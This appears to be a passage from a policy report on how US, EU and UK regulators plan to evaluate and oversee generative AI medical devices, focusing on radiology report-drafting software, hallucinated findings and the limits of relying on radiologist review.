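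In August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that makes this dependence more explicit. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA proposes assessing risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The proposal treats a function under continuous clinician supervision differently from one that acts alone, and a risk score differently from a strongly worded recommendation.

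A draft report is hard to place on the first axis. It takes no action, but it already reads like a finished medical opinion, and a hurried radiologist may sign it after a glance. If the FDA rated it low-risk because a radiologist reviews it, the agency would be assuming that the review works. Covington notes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each risk level would require or how the levels correspond to the three existing device classes.

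The January 2025 draft guidance gives more detail on how to test people and software together. Its validation section includes advice on how and when the performance of the "human-device team" should affect study design, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-Enabled Software Functions*, add that the draft has detailed recommendations on use-related risks, user interface design and user testing.

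For a report-drafting device, a study of the human-device team would compare the errors in the drafts with those left in the signed reports. Usability testing, which is narrower in scope, can show that radiologists understand the screen and know how to correct a sentence, but they may still believe a false sentence and leave it in.

The August 2026 discussion paper proposes evaluating generative devices somewhat as hospitals evaluate clinicians, because no manufacturer can test every possible input. According to Mondaq, the first stage would benchmark the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and performance in new settings. The second, clinical confirmation, would show that the device works under real or realistic conditions.

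Both stages could miss hallucinations. A language model trained without images outscored radiologists on a benchmark of chest X-ray questions, so a benchmark for imaging software should include a version with the images removed. Clinical confirmation can involve running the software on old patient data or shadow deployment, in which it processes current patients' scans but clinicians do not act on the results. These methods can measure how often a draft is wrong, but not how often a radiologist would accept the error. A prospective study in which radiologists use the drafts could measure both.

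Covington reports that the FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for strong monitoring afterwards. This is attractive for software that changes often, but its success depends on what the hospital monitors. Suppose 200 drafts in a month contain a serious invented finding, and radiologists correct 150 of them and sign the other 50. After an update, the software makes as many errors, but radiologists trust it more and correct only 100. Counting corrections would suggest that errors had fallen by a third, when the number in signed reports had doubled. To detect this, a second radiologist would have to reread a random sample of signed reports without seeing the drafts.

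Relying on radiologist review is harder to justify for reconstruction software. Granstedt and colleagues, all FDA staff, point out that the errors of conventional image enhancement are predictable enough for a radiologist to adapt. For example, if a smoothing filter seems to have blurred a lesion, the radiologist can switch it off. A manufacturer of AI reconstruction software would have to supply a comparison image before it could rely on the radiologist in the same way in its safety case.

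The discussion paper does not settle any of these questions. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and doesn't address whether the agency has legal authority for the approaches it discusses. The agency took comments until 19 October 2026. Its earlier work on AI devices went from a discussion paper in April 2019 to final guidance on change control plans in December 2024. At the same pace, final guidance on generative devices would arrive in 2032.

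FDA practice may develop before formal rules do. According to Covington, the agency authorised the first change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress passed section 515C. Other manufacturers could similarly learn what evidence the FDA accepts from its first decisions on report-drafting devices.

### Human oversight in the EU and the UK

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

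These duties apply to the developer and the hospital, so they come closer than the US rules to governing the radiologist's review. But awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since clinicians in one experiment followed wrong AI advice even after researchers had warned them about it. A hospital could teach its radiologists about the bias and still give them too little time to check each draft.

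The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as selecting job applicants, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Under the Act as adopted, those products include medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, so the August 2028 date applies to most diagnostic imaging software. The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

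In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs AI Airlock, a programme in which companies work with the regulator to test AI devices and the evidence for them. Such pilots can inform later guidance but do not set rules for other manufacturers. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that, at an industry conference in October 2026, US and UK officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI.
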